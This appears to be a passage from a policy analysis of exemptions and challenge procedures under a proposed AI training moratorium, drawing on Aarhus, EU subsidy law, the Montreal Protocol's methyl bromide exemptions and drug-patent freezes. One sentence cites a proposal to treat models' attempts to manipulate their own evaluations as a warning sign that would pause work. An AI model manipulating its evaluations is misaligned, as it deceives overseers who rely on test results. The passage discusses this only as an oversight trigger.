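The committee must answer complaints but can't cancel a permit, and its findings carry full weight only after the member governments endorse them, at meetings three or four years apart. ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained in 2008 that NGOs could hardly ever challenge EU decisions in court. The committee finished its findings against the EU in 2017. The EU resisted them at that year's meeting, and the members put off their decision until 2021, 13 years after the complaint. By then the EU had given NGOs wider rights.

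### Rivals who contest EU approvals

EU law bans most government subsidies that distort trade between member countries, but the Commission can approve exceptions. A competitor of the subsidized company is in much the same position as a rival of the medical developer. The Commission must examine the competitor's complaint and, if it sees no case, say so and let the competitor comment. The competitor can also sue. If the Commission approved the subsidy without a full investigation, the competitor need only argue that there were serious doubts. After a full investigation, the competitor must show that the subsidy substantially affects its market position.

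Ryanair has used these rights heavily, suing over at least 16 approvals of pandemic aid to other airlines. It won at least half a dozen of the cases, though it seems to have lost more. Winning did not always change much. In 2021 the EU's General Court annulled approvals for KLM and the Portuguese airline TAP because the Commission had not explained them properly. But the court left the money in place, and the Commission approved both again within about two months. In 2023 the court annulled the approval of Lufthansa's €6 billion rescue, after the company had repaid the money.

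Rivals have persuaded courts to overturn only a handful of the thousands of mergers the European Commission has approved since 1990. Independent record labels succeeded in 2006 in the Sony BMG case, but the Commission investigated again and reapproved the merger in 2007, and a higher court set aside the 2006 ruling in 2008.

Rivals improve the Commission's information, even though this record makes them look like a nuisance. The government that pays a subsidy and the company that receives it both want approval, so the file is one-sided until someone else adds to it. A rival airline knows what a route costs to run and has an incentive to do the arithmetic. Its self-interest is a reason to check its claims, which is often easy because they concern figures.

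Governments, competitors and NGOs have had different rights to challenge subsidies approved by the European Commission. In 2014 the Commission approved British support for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station. Austria sued and lost on the merits. Greenpeace Energy, a German electricity cooperative, also sued with several other suppliers, but the judges refused to hear the case because the subsidy did not affect the group differently from the rest of the market. Two Austrian environmental groups complained to the Aarhus committee, which found in 2021 that the EU was in breach because NGOs had no way to contest such approvals. In 2025 the Commission introduced a procedure that lets environmental groups ask it to review some approvals.

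### Whistleblowers in the draft treaties

Article X of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website gives individuals a protected right to report. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers, officials and anyone else with material information who reports in good faith. The agency must keep confidential channels that allow anonymous reports, and governments must prevent retaliation. Non-disclosure agreements that would limit a report are void, and mistreating a whistleblower is itself a breach of the treaty. Scher and colleagues also count on whistleblowers to help find hidden chips and verify the limits on research.

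The whistleblower protection in If Anyone Builds It covers reports of breaches and of "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction". An engineer on the medical project who thought the exemption was a dangerous mistake might qualify even though the run was lawful, but one who thought it a less serious mistake probably would not. The text doesn't entitle a whistleblower to learn what the agency did with the report. It protects only individuals, so a campaign group or company could not claim protection, though its staff could.

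| Route | Who can use it | What officials must do | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Take the complaint into account | To inform |
| EU AI Act, Article 89 | Companies that build on the model | Nothing specific | To inform |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | A majority of the expert panel | Nothing; the Commission may act | To inform |
| SB 53 | Anyone, about critical incidents | Receive the report | To inform |
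| Draft treaties | Individuals, anonymously if they wish | Protect the whistleblower | To inform |
| Aarhus committee | Any member of the public | Reply within five months | To an answer |
| EU subsidy cases | Competitors | Examine the complaint | To an answer, and often to sue |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Anyone who has lost money or property | Defend the case, if sued | To sue |

### Secrets, floods and filters

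The Aarhus Convention is the best evidence that outsiders report breaches that governments ignore, since the public brought nearly all of its compliance cases. A government may stay silent about another country's breach because it has similar breaches at home. Silence is even more likely in an AI agreement led by the United States and China, because states that depend on either for chips have a reason not to complain about it.

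Outsiders can complain only about what they know. The Midas Project could make its case because SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks. The book treaty keeps declared runs confidential, so a campaign group might not know that the medical run existed. A right to complain would be useful only if the review body published a summary of each request, including the run's size, purpose, types of data and planned safety tests. Almost none of this information would help anyone copy the model.

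The fear of too many complaints has some basis. Before a reform in 2013, the European Commission received more than 300 subsidy complaints a year and considered many of them unsupported or unrelated to competition. The reform introduced a compulsory form and restricted formal complaints to interested parties.

Suppose an AI review body receives 200 complaints a year, of which 10 are well founded, and a full investigation takes 20 working days of staff time. Investigating every complaint would take 4,000 days, or about 18 full-time staff. If a half-day screening lets through nine of the 10 well-founded complaints and a tenth of the others, the body investigates 28, and the total, including screening, falls to 660 days, or three staff. The screening would reject one well-founded complaint a year, which the complainant could resubmit with more evidence.

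Screening would work less well if AI tools made complaints almost effortless to write, as they may. If the body received 2,000 complaints and still only 10 were good, it would need more than 23 staff even with screening. Requiring complainants to give their names would discourage some of these complaints, but insiders would still need an anonymous channel. A modest fee, refunded if the complaint passes screening, would probably discourage more.

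Standing tests are a cruder filter and suit this subject badly. The European judges turned away Greenpeace Energy because the subsidy affected it no more than other suppliers. By the same reasoning, a company that stood to lose a few customers could contest a training run, but nobody could contest one on the grounds that it endangered everyone equally. The California nonprofits had to describe a threat of human extinction as a drain on their budgets. A better test is what kind of organization is complaining. Under EU environmental law, an NGO can request a review if it is independent and non-profit, has existed for more than two years, and works on the subject of its complaint.

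An independent panel would do more than complaints from competitors or civil society, because its members could read the confidential file that complainants cannot see. The EU's scientific panel is a reasonable template with two changes. First, a third of the members should be enough to send an exemption back, rather than a majority, since experts often disagree about a model nobody has trained. Second, the review body should have to reconsider the exemption and give reasons, whereas the Commission can choose whether to act. Members would need security clearance and could have no financial ties to any developer, which would rule out many of the people best able to judge.

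### A rival firm and a campaign group

Suppose the review body publishes a summary of the medical run and opens a 30-day objection period. A rival developer reads that the model will have 100 billion parameters and that training will use 5×10^24 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the run would cover about 8.3 trillion tokens. If the world's medical literature came to 100 billion tokens, the model would have to train on all of it 83 times. The rival could fairly argue that the developer must be planning to train mostly on other data.

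The developer might answer that it will train mostly on images. A pathology slide can have 10 billion pixels, which gives about 39 million tokens if each 16-by-16-pixel square is one token. About 213,000 slides would then supply enough tokens for the run, and inspectors could ask to see them. The rival may have complained only to delay a competitor, but its complaint would still have led the developer to make a claim that somebody could verify.

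A campaign group is less likely to do that arithmetic. It might notice that the summary lists no test for hacking ability, or that the company once sold a general chatbot as a medical assistant. A worried engineer may also go to it first. Other groups, such as patients' organisations, might want to challenge refusals, and could have evidence that a refusal would lead to deaths. A right to contest only approvals would exclude them and bias the system further towards refusal.

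Competitors and civil society groups should both have a right to an answer, and much sooner than the Aarhus committee's five months, which is more than twice the length of the medical run. If outsiders had 10 days to complain and the panel had 10 more to report, states would have the last 10 days of the objection period to act on its findings. Once training began, complaints about the exemption's conditions could go straight to the inspectors.

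A right to sue over the safety judgment is harder to justify, because it would let a private company delay a competitor's training run without any government taking responsibility for the dispute. The company should have a narrower right to an exemption on the same terms if its own project is materially the same. A campaign group would not have that right. If the review body rejected the panel's advice, the group would need a member state to take up the case.

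National courts might hear competitors and civil society groups anyway. If the medical developer trained its model in California, nonprofits could sue it there under the same law as the five companies, and a judge might stop a run that the review body had approved. The treaty would have to specify whether an exemption is a defence in such a case. States might be more willing to allow that defence if outsiders had already had a hearing.

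## Does scrutiny by other states keep exemptions few?

The best test is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Every year for two decades, its members reviewed requests for exemptions from its ban on methyl bromide, a gas that growers inject into soil to kill pests. The ban began in 2005 for developed countries and in 2015 for developing ones. Exemptions for developed countries fell from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to 2.85 tonnes in 2025. Review by other governments explains part of that fall, but growers were also finding substitutes, and some governments wanted to stop using the gas anyway.

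### How a grower obtained an exemption

Growers applied to their own government first. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collected applications, and the government chose which to send on. After the international decision, EPA wrote a rule that allowed production. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

The treaty's members had agreed on the criteria in 1997, in the UN Environment Programme's *Decision IX/6*. A use is "critical" if losing methyl bromide would cause a "significant market disruption" and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. Users must also do everything feasible to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks must be insufficient, and the country must be working on alternatives. The requesting government decides for itself whether there would be such a disruption.

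A committee of experts (18 in 2024) reviews the other criteria and works by consensus. It can recommend all, part or none of a request, or declare itself "unable to assess" and ask for more information. *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the treaty's technical panel, TEAP, sets out the committee's "standard presumptions". For most diseases of strawberries and vegetables, the committee allows 20 grams per square metre under ordinary plastic sheets and 12.5 grams under films that hold the gas in. If a government asked for 20 tonnes to treat 100 hectares, and its laws allowed those films, the committee would cut the request to 12.5 tonnes.

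All member governments then decide at their annual meeting. A government that wanted to keep an exemption had to submit its case again, so no other government had to accuse it of anything to start a review. That may be why governments used this process every year, while no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The dispute over the first exemptions

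At their November 2003 meeting in Nairobi, the members failed to agree on exemptions for 2005. The European Union wanted annual decisions and shrinking amounts. The United States wanted exemptions lasting several years, and defended its large request by citing the lack of affordable alternatives. In March 2004 the members held an extraordinary meeting, the first in the treaty's history, to settle the matter.

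In *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004), IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, mentions rumours that the United States might leave the treaty over methyl bromide exemptions. Developing countries feared that their farmers would give up methyl bromide and then lose sales to American and European farmers who still had it. Many delegates also disliked that the committee gave governments the "benefit of the doubt" when it could not check their claims.

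Europe's position was awkward because Italy and Spain had also made large requests, and the European Commission (2004) acknowledged that some of the demands for far-reaching exemptions came from inside the EU. The British government, which had also applied, told Parliament that methyl bromide "should not be phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard, 2004). The treaty had limited developed countries to 30% of their 1991 level in 2003 and 2004, yet the United States received exemptions for 2005 of about 37% of its 1991 level.

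The compromise exempted 13,256 tonnes across 11 countries, for 2005 only. No country could produce or import more than 30% of its 1991 level, and any country with a larger exemption had to take the rest from stocks. The members approved everything the committee had recommended, plus a Spanish request it had not recommended. Later in 2004 they approved more, which brought the total to 16,050 tonnes. So the objectors won annual decisions and a limit on new production, but hardly reduced the amounts exempted.

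### Tonnes requested and approved

Each cell gives the tonnes requested, then the tonnes approved. The last column includes smaller users such as Australia and Canada.

| Year | United States | European Union | Israel | Japan | All developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 / 9,553 | 5,754 / 4,393 | 1,117 / 1,089 | 748 / 748 | 18,704 / 16,050 |
| 2007 | 7,418 / 6,749 | 1,240 / 689 | 1,237 / 967 | 652 / 636 | 10,678 / 9,161 |
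| 2009 | 4,958 / 4,262 | None | 699 / 611 | 509 / 305 | 6,244 / 5,255 |
| 2011 | 2,388 / 2,055 | None | 232 / 0 | 249 / 240 | 2,928 / 2,343 |
| 2013 | 692 / 562 | None | None | 3 / 3 | 741 / 611 |
| 2015 | 377 / 377 | None | None | None | 412 / 412 |
| 2017 | 3 / 0 | None | None | None | 38 / 35 |
| 2024 | None | None | None | None | 18 / 4 |
| 2025 | None | None | None | None | 2.85 / 2.85 |

From 2005 to 2013 the members approved 14% to 20% less than developed countries requested, except in 2010, when they approved 4% less. Withdrawn requests, such as Israel's for 2011, may explain some of these differences. The United States received about 90% of what it asked for, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

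The committee's recommendations seem to have determined most of the amounts. In UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which approved the 2025 exemption, the members still acknowledged that they all "should strive to respect" the committee's results.

Developing countries did somewhat worse. Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa together received 79% of what they requested between 2015 and 2023. For 2015, their first year, developing countries lost a third of their request, while the United States lost less than a tonne. But the United States had already spent a decade learning what the committee would accept, so the difference is weak evidence of favouritism.

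Canada, the last country with an exemption, said it would not apply for one for 2026. As of July 2026, UNEP's list of exemption decisions ended with 2025.

### How much was the reviewers' doing?

Approvals for developed countries fell by 15,780 tonnes between 2005 and 2016. One way to divide up that fall is to compare each year's requests with the amount approved for the year before. Governments requested less than that amount every year, which accounts for about 8,675 tonnes, or 55% of the fall. The other 45% comes from approvals that were smaller than the requests.

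Those shares could overstate or understate the effect of review. A government that expects a cut may ask for more than it needs, and a steady cut of about 15% looks a little like one that both sides expected. But governments may also have asked for less because they knew the committee would reject a weak case, and this method doesn't count that reduction.

Comparing crops within one country better shows the effect of substitutes. American requests for tomato fields fell by 98% between 2005 and 2012, while those for strawberry fields fell by 69%. The same government made both sets of requests and the same committee reviewed them, so the difference must come from the crops and the places where they grow. California, where most American strawberries grow, restricted the use of one leading substitute, and the maker of another withdrew it from the American market in 2012 after public opposition.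 Other American users, including growers of ginger and tobacco, switched to alternatives and left the programme, according to EPA's *List of Critical Uses*.

Canada's exemption for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island shows how little annual review could do when there was no substitute. The approved amount was 5.261 tonnes every year from 2011 to 2020. The province would not let the nursery use the other fumigants because it feared for the groundwater. The amount fell only once the nursery began to grow plants indoors without soil. The committee had pushed in that direction, and the criteria required Canada to fund research into alternatives, so review probably helped bring about the substitute.

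Domestic politics mattered too. Spain's methyl bromide exemption for strawberries fell from 556 tonnes in 2005 to less than a tenth of a tonne in 2007, when American strawberry growers still had nearly 1,500 tonnes. Soils, pests and climate differ between the two countries, but the EU had also decided to stop using the chemical this way. EU growers used only 2,530 of the 4,393 tonnes approved for 2005, so European authorities and growers cut more after the international decision than the reviewers had cut before it.

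Researchers disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. The sociologist Brian Gareau has argued that the exemptions let the United States protect its strawberry growers and delayed the end of methyl bromide. Edward Parson, a historian of the treaty, gives its expert panels much of the credit for faster cuts in other ozone-depleting chemicals, because the panels brought in industry specialists who knew which substitutes worked. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of the early cuts in those chemicals anyway, out of self-interest.

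The methyl bromide record gives each of these arguments some support, but review there seems to have been better at preventing growth than at forcing reductions, an effect none of them describes. In 2004 the members told applicants to avoid any increase in use except in unforeseen circumstances, and the committee treated the latest approval as the baseline for the next request. In 20 years the total for developed countries never rose.

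### What escaped review

The treaty has never capped quarantine and pre-shipment uses, such as fumigating logs or grain to kill pests before export, and each government decides which of its uses qualify. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), these uses fell 27%, from 10,956 tonnes in 2010 to 8,003 tonnes in 2024. Critical-use exemptions for developed countries fell 99.9% over the same period, and by 2024 the uncapped uses were about 2,000 times as large as those exemptions.

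This comparison favours review by other states, but exporters had less freedom to switch than growers because importing countries often require fumigation with methyl bromide. Without a cap, quarantine use grew a great deal in some countries, rising in India from 379 tonnes to 1,707. New Zealand's use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to six in 2022 after its own regulator tightened the rules, although no international limit applied.

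Whether a country has broken the treaty can also depend on whether its use is subject to review. Sri Lanka reported about 57 tonnes for 2024, when it had no exemption, then corrected its report and confirmed that the gas was for quarantine. The original report may have been a clerical mistake. Argentina, whose last exemption was for 2022, reported about 32 tonnes for 2025 and had not explained them by late August 2026.

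Stockpiles were a bigger gap in the early years. The criteria allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the whole American exemption for 2005, but the members still let the United States produce or import up to 7,659 tonnes. TEAP points out that the stocks were private property, that some belonged to foreign or exempt users, and that any trade needs a reserve. But the stocks fell by about 3,000 tonnes in 2005, and farmers may have used some of that gas on top of the amounts in the annual figures. Only countries that apply for exemptions must report their stocks. The committee does not know what happened to the stocks of countries that stopped applying, and in 2024 it thought that unreported stocks might total about 1,000 tonnes.

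### Exemptions that states grant themselves

The Montreal Protocol has a small exemption of this kind. UNEP's *Decision IX/7* lets a government use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency just by notifying the treaty's secretariat, and the review comes afterwards. The limit is so low that a large country would gain little by abusing it, but it is seven times Canada's last exemption.

Under EU pesticide law, a member country can authorise a prohibited pesticide for up to 120 days in an emergency. It must inform the other members but does not need their approval. In 2018 the EU banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Eleven countries then allowed them or a similar product on sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. The EU's food safety agency examined 17 of these authorisations and found them all justified. Countries kept granting such authorisations until the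 Court of Justice restricted them in January 2023.

So self-granted exemptions can last for years without being unreasonable, at least by the criteria that reviewers apply. Japan also granted its own whaling permits, but these fared worse once judges examined them. In both cases outside scrutiny came late, whereas methyl bromide users had to justify their requests before they received any gas.

### What would carry over to AI training

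Methyl bromide is easy to count because a few factories make it and ships carry it through ports. Reviewers could count FLOP too, but less reliably, since they would depend partly on the developer's logs. They could also adopt standard presumptions, such as that a developer will use the most efficient published training method. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, that presumption would cut the FLOP in a request to repeat the medical run by two thirds after one year.

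But the danger would not fall in proportion to exempted FLOP. A tonne of methyl bromide does the same damage whoever releases it, so a 14% cut in emissions prevents 14% of the harm. Cutting the medical run's FLOP by 14%, however, would produce practically the same model, and the more efficient repeat would be no safer than the original. A moratorium's members could report that exempted FLOP was falling every year while the exempted models became more capable.

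Substitutes would help with some requests. The medical developer might adapt an existing public model, as a tomato grower might switch fumigants, and reviewers could ask for evidence that it had tried. A company that wants the most capable general model in the world has no substitute, because that capability is what it would be selling.

The treaty also had many users with competing interests, and some members that requested no exemptions. Colombia, which had used no methyl bromide since 1997, could press others to stop without putting a request of its own at risk. Under the two-power agreement, the United States and China would be both the main reviewers and the most likely applicants, so they might trade approvals. Giving countries without large AI companies a vote would make that harder.

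Growers need the gas every season, so a committee can reduce the amount each year. But reviewers would have only one chance to cut a single training run, and a process that took up to three years would be useless for a 71-day project. Annual renewal would suit a standing exemption for safety research much better.

Although methyl bromide gives no country a military advantage, a dispute over fumigating fields with it led to rumours that the United States would leave the treaty. A government that believed a training run would decide a future war would resist review much harder, and might insist that military runs be left out of the review process, as quarantine uses of methyl bromide were. Other states might then see approved exemptions fall every year without learning whether the total amount of training had fallen.

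## Can a state use challenges to slow a rival's AI program?

A state could easily use challenges to slow a rival's AI program if filing one automatically stopped training. If a government spent $200,000 on lawyers and technical experts to contest the Canadian medical run, and the developer had to stop for 30 days, the idle chips would cost the developer about $4 million at the rental prices used earlier. That is 20 times what the challenger spent. A challenger that cared more about the delay than the ruling would benefit even if it lost the case.

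### Raising a rival's costs

Economists have studied the same behaviour among companies. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply to drive smaller ones out. Predatory pricing is expensive because the large firm loses money faster than its victims do. Raising a rival's costs can be almost free, for instance when a dominant firm lobbies for a mandatory product standard that it already meets. The dominant firm gains at once, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less. A threat to raise a rival's costs is therefore more credible than a threat of predatory pricing.

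In one economic model, a dominant firm profits from a rule that raises its rivals' costs if the rule raises the market price by more than the firm's own average cost. For example, suppose the firm has half the market, and a 1% price rise leads its small rivals to produce 1% more and customers to buy 0.5% less. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by $5, so the firm profits if the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost. A government could likewise favour slow reviews for everyone if its own companies had fewer training runs awaiting review than its rival's.

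Salop and Scheffman thought that courts often face no difficult trade-off when a firm raises its rivals' costs, because higher costs generally mean higher prices. The comparison fails on this point because a challenge to a training run might prevent a catastrophe, even if the government that filed it only wanted to hurt a competitor.

### The test for a sham lawsuit

American antitrust law generally protects companies that sue or petition the government, even if they hope to damage a competitor. It does not protect "sham" lawsuits, which the Supreme Court defined with a two-part test in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). First, the lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. Only then may a judge consider the company's motive, asking whether it was using the legal process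 itself, rather than the outcome, to harm a competitor.

In that case, film studios had sued a Palm Springs resort that rented videodiscs to its guests, and lost. The resort argued that the studios had never believed in their own claim. The justices held that this didn't matter because the law on videodisc rentals was unsettled and the studios had probable cause to sue. The Ninth Circuit (2024) applied the same test when a Hollywood hotel developer accused a rival property owner of using environmental lawsuits to extort money, and the property owner won.

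Almost any challenge to the medical run would pass this test, because a reasonable expert could always argue that the model might become dangerous.

A series of challenges is easier to condemn than a single one. In 1972 the US Supreme Court refused to protect trucking companies accused of opposing their competitors' applications "with or without probable cause, and regardless of the merits". A state that contested every Canadian exemption might fit that description, but a state that sincerely thought all exemptions were dangerous would also contest every one.

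### How long could challenges delay the medical run?

Suppose each challenge freezes training for 30 days and the challenger may file again. If it files on the day each freeze ends, the developer never trains. If it needs a week to prepare each complaint, and the developer trains during that week, it can file 11 times before the 71 days of training are complete, and the project takes 401 days.

A treaty could instead require all states to combine their objections into one challenge, with a single freeze on training. Or it could let training continue until a panel makes a preliminary finding that the complaint has some merit. The table is based on the assumption that such a panel accepts 10% of baseless complaints.

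| Rule | Average number of freezes | Days added | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, filing as soon as a freeze ends | Endless | The run never finishes | $135,000 a day |
| No limit, a week between freezes | 11 | 330 | $44 million |
| One challenge per state, five hostile states in turn | 5 | 150 | $20 million |
| One consolidated challenge | 1 | 30 | $4 million |
| Freeze only after a preliminary finding, weekly complaints | 1.1 | 33 | $4.4 million |
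| One consolidated challenge, freeze only after a finding | 0.1 | 3 | $0.4 million |

A limit of one challenge per state is weak, because a state can ask its allies to file. Requiring a preliminary finding before a freeze would prevent nearly as much delay as consolidating challenges, and states could still complain again when they learned something new. But the panel would wrongly reject some good complaints. If it rejected 20% of them, one in five of the dangerous runs that states challenged would continue without a freeze. The panel would also need a few days to decide, and the developer would keep training during that time unless states had to file before the run began.

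### Drug companies that froze competitors twice

The United States once had something close to the rule with no limit. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company can apply to the FDA to sell a generic copy of a medicine before the patents expire, if it certifies that they are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot approve the copy for 30 months unless the generic company wins in court first. In *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris* (2003), the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, told senators that the FDA did not check whether patents on its list covered the medicine.

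A brand-name company could therefore list another patent and sue again. Biovail, the maker of Tiazac, lost its case against the generic company Andrx, and the freeze would have ended by February 2001. Just before then, according to the FTC's complaint, Biovail bought exclusive rights to a new patent and listed it, which allowed a second lawsuit and a second freeze. Biovail settled with the FTC in 2002 and agreed not to trigger another freeze.

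The FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (July 2002) found that, for eight drugs between 1992 and 2000, brand-name companies had listed another patent after a generic company applied for approval. The extra freezes lasted from four to 40 months. Courts had ruled on four of the later patents and found each one invalid or not infringed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* reports that some experts thought there had been only a few isolated cases, which existing procedures could handle. The eight drugs were a small share of the 104 in the FTC study for which a generic company had contested a patent, but six of the eight cases dated from 1998 or later, so the tactic seemed to be spreading.

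The first freeze did much less harm. The FDA took an average of 25 and a half months to review a generic drug when nobody sued, so most of a 30-month freeze overlapped with a review the company needed anyway. A moratorium could create the same overlap by hearing challenges while the review body is still considering the application. A freeze that begins after training starts delays the developer for its full length.

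### What is a delay worth?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Six consecutive 30-day freezes on American frontier runs would use up that lead if Chinese developers kept training. Delay could also reduce the computation a competitor needs. If the operations needed for a given ability keep falling by a factor of three each year, they fall by about 9% in 30 days and by 63% in 330 days. A competitor that began the medical project 330 days late could match it with about 1.9×10^24 FLOP, instead of 5×10^24.

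Both estimates would change under a moratorium. The threefold trend comes from years without the restrictions on research and large runs that the drafts would impose. Progress in those years was also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture used in today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The effect of a 30-day delay could therefore range from very small to large, depending on the year.

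If the restrictions worked, freezing a run would give a rival less technical advantage than it would now. But exempted runs would be the only lawful way to train above the limit, so a government might care more about delaying one of them than about delaying one of the dozens of large runs that companies carry out today.

### When retaliation restrains challengers

A state that challenges its rival's run can expect a challenge to its own. Suppose two states each always have one exempted run under way and decide in each round whether to challenge the other's. A state loses *c* by filing a challenge and gains *G* from the rival's delay, while the rival loses *L*. If *G* is greater than *c*, a state gains by challenging in any single round, whatever the other does. But if both challenge, each ends up with *G* − *c* − *L*. When *L* is greater than *G* − *c*, both would have been better off if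 neither had challenged.

Repetition can solve this problem. Suppose each state refrains until the other challenges, and from then on challenges every time. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. Restraint then holds if

δ ≥ (*G* − *c*) / *L*.

Suppose that freezing the medical run costs Canada $5 million, its rival gains $1 million from the delay, and filing costs $200,000. Restraint then requires a δ of at least 0.16, which almost any government would have. A frontier run could require a much higher δ. If the two states care only about which of them is ahead, the challenger gains exactly what the target loses. With a loss of $200 million and a filing cost of $5 million, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.975. The value of δ also reflects the chance that the agreement will still exist in the next round, so a state that sees a 10% risk of collapse cannot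 have a δ above 0.9. Two such states would challenge every such run. The prospect of mutual blocking would not deter them, because if neither gains ground on the other, each loses only its filing costs.

The United States and China have moved from retaliation to restraint before. In September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each government suspended its measure for a year. Both measures had hurt industries that could identify their losses, which may have made a truce easier to reach than it would be in a competition to train the better AI model.

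A state may also retaliate against an honest safety complaint because it mistakes the complaint for an attack. If each state copies the other's last move, one misunderstanding sets off a chain of alternating challenges. Game theorists have found that strategies that sometimes forgive do better when players make mistakes. If a panel publicly called a complaint reasonable, the target would have a good reason not to retaliate.

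Restraint in filing challenges can also do harm. If Washington and Beijing each know that a complaint will bring one in return, neither may object to a dangerous training run by the other.

### Two vetoes or fifteen votes

Under the two-power agreement, either power can veto a run without filing a complaint, and the other will know whom to retaliate against. If the two stop holding back their vetoes, no one will get an exemption, which opponents of exemptions might welcome. The two powers could also allow each other's runs while still blocking those of countries without a veto.

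In the book treaty's council, a state would need five others to join it in blocking an exemption. This makes a purely strategic objection harder to organise, but it also makes retaliation harder. Some of the six might have no training runs (*L* is zero in the formula), so the target would have to threaten something other than training runs, such as their supply of chips. A powerful state could also ask a small ally to lead the objection and take the blame.

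Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman suggests that the United States and China agree beforehand on warning signs, such as growing attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, that would slow or pause specified work. If an agreed test result triggers a pause, no government has to bring a challenge, so there is less to retaliate against. Governments would still argue over whether a warning sign had appeared.

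### Secrets and bargains

A state may challenge a rival's exemption more to see the case file than to cause delay. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used equipment placed with UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN's knowledge, according to a 1999 Washington Post investigation. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the disclosure gave other governments a reason to believe the accusation.

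Leaks can also happen by accident. In a patent dispute between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out all the confidential parts of an expert's report, and Samsung employees received the terms of Apple's licence agreement with Nokia. In 2014 a judge ordered the law firm to pay more than $2 million in costs, though he found no bad faith. The payment could not undo the disclosure, just as a penalty could not undo the leak of an efficient training method to a rival developer.

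The United States and China have less reason to use challenges to learn about training runs, because they already receive information about declared runs under the two-power agreement. A third country would have more to learn from a challenge.

A state may also object in order to win concessions for dropping its objection. In 2018 the American chip company Qualcomm needed approval from nine competition authorities to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. Eight approved, but China, then in a trade war with the United States, had not decided by the July deadline. Qualcomm gave up and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee. China's government said the matter had nothing to do with trade. But when Trump and Xi agreed to a tariff truce that December, the White House announced that Xi was open to approving the deal if it were presented again. Qualcomm was no longer pursuing it.

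Turkey did better when it held up Sweden's entry into NATO from 2022, accusing Sweden of sheltering Kurdish militants. During the delay, Turkey's president also pressed the US for fighter jets. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's membership on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government approved a $23 billion sale of F-16s. Sweden had also tightened its terrorism laws, so the jets were not all Turkey got in return, but Sweden could not have supplied them.

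A country that held up the medical run could similarly ask Canada for fishing rights in return for dropping its challenge. Since December 2018, American federal courts have had to approve any payment to someone who drops an objection to a class action settlement. A moratorium could require states to disclose what they received for withdrawing a challenge. That would expose a written bargain, but governments can easily hide an unwritten one by announcing the withdrawal and the concession a few months apart.

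### Remedies that other systems have tried

The reform of American drug law limited the freeze but not the lawsuit. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Gives Boost to Generics* explains that, from 18 August 2003, an FDA rule allowed only one 30-month freeze per application. Congress put a similar limit into law that December. The FTC credited the FDA rule with speeding up generic competition for Paxil, an antidepressant. But according to the Pink Sheet's *Waxman/Hatch Reforms Still Allow Multiple 30-Month Stays, PhRMA Says*, the drug industry's lobby group argued that multiple freezes were still possible in some cases, and the FDA agreed in draft guidance.

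Under the reform, a company with a sound later patent could still sue and ask a judge for an injunction, so the limit did little harm to honest claims. A quota of one freeze per training run could do more harm, because danger may appear late. If a test on day 40 showed that the medical model could break into computer systems, an earlier, weaker challenge might already have used up the only freeze. An exception for new evidence would help, but it could be abused, since Biovail's patent was also new. The safest exception would require a preliminary finding before a second freeze.

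Expiry dates on freezes limit the damage a bad challenge can do, but they also encourage challengers to pad their challenges with extra claims. Before 1998, brand-name drug companies claimed infringement of three patents in only one of nine lawsuits over the best-selling drugs. From 1998, they claimed three or more in five of eight. Cases with more patents take longer, so more freezes may run to their full length. If an honest challenge is complicated, however, its freeze might expire before anyone has examined it.

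Requiring challengers to give reasons has not worked well on its own. Drug companies can also petition the FDA to reject a competitor's product on safety grounds, and they must explain their objection and disclose who is paying them. RAPS (2016), a society for regulatory specialists, reported that since 2008 the FDA had approved fewer than one petition for every ten it had denied. The FDA complains in RAPS's *FDA Raises Concerns With 505(q) Petitions* that the law still does not discourage petitions meant mainly to delay competitors.

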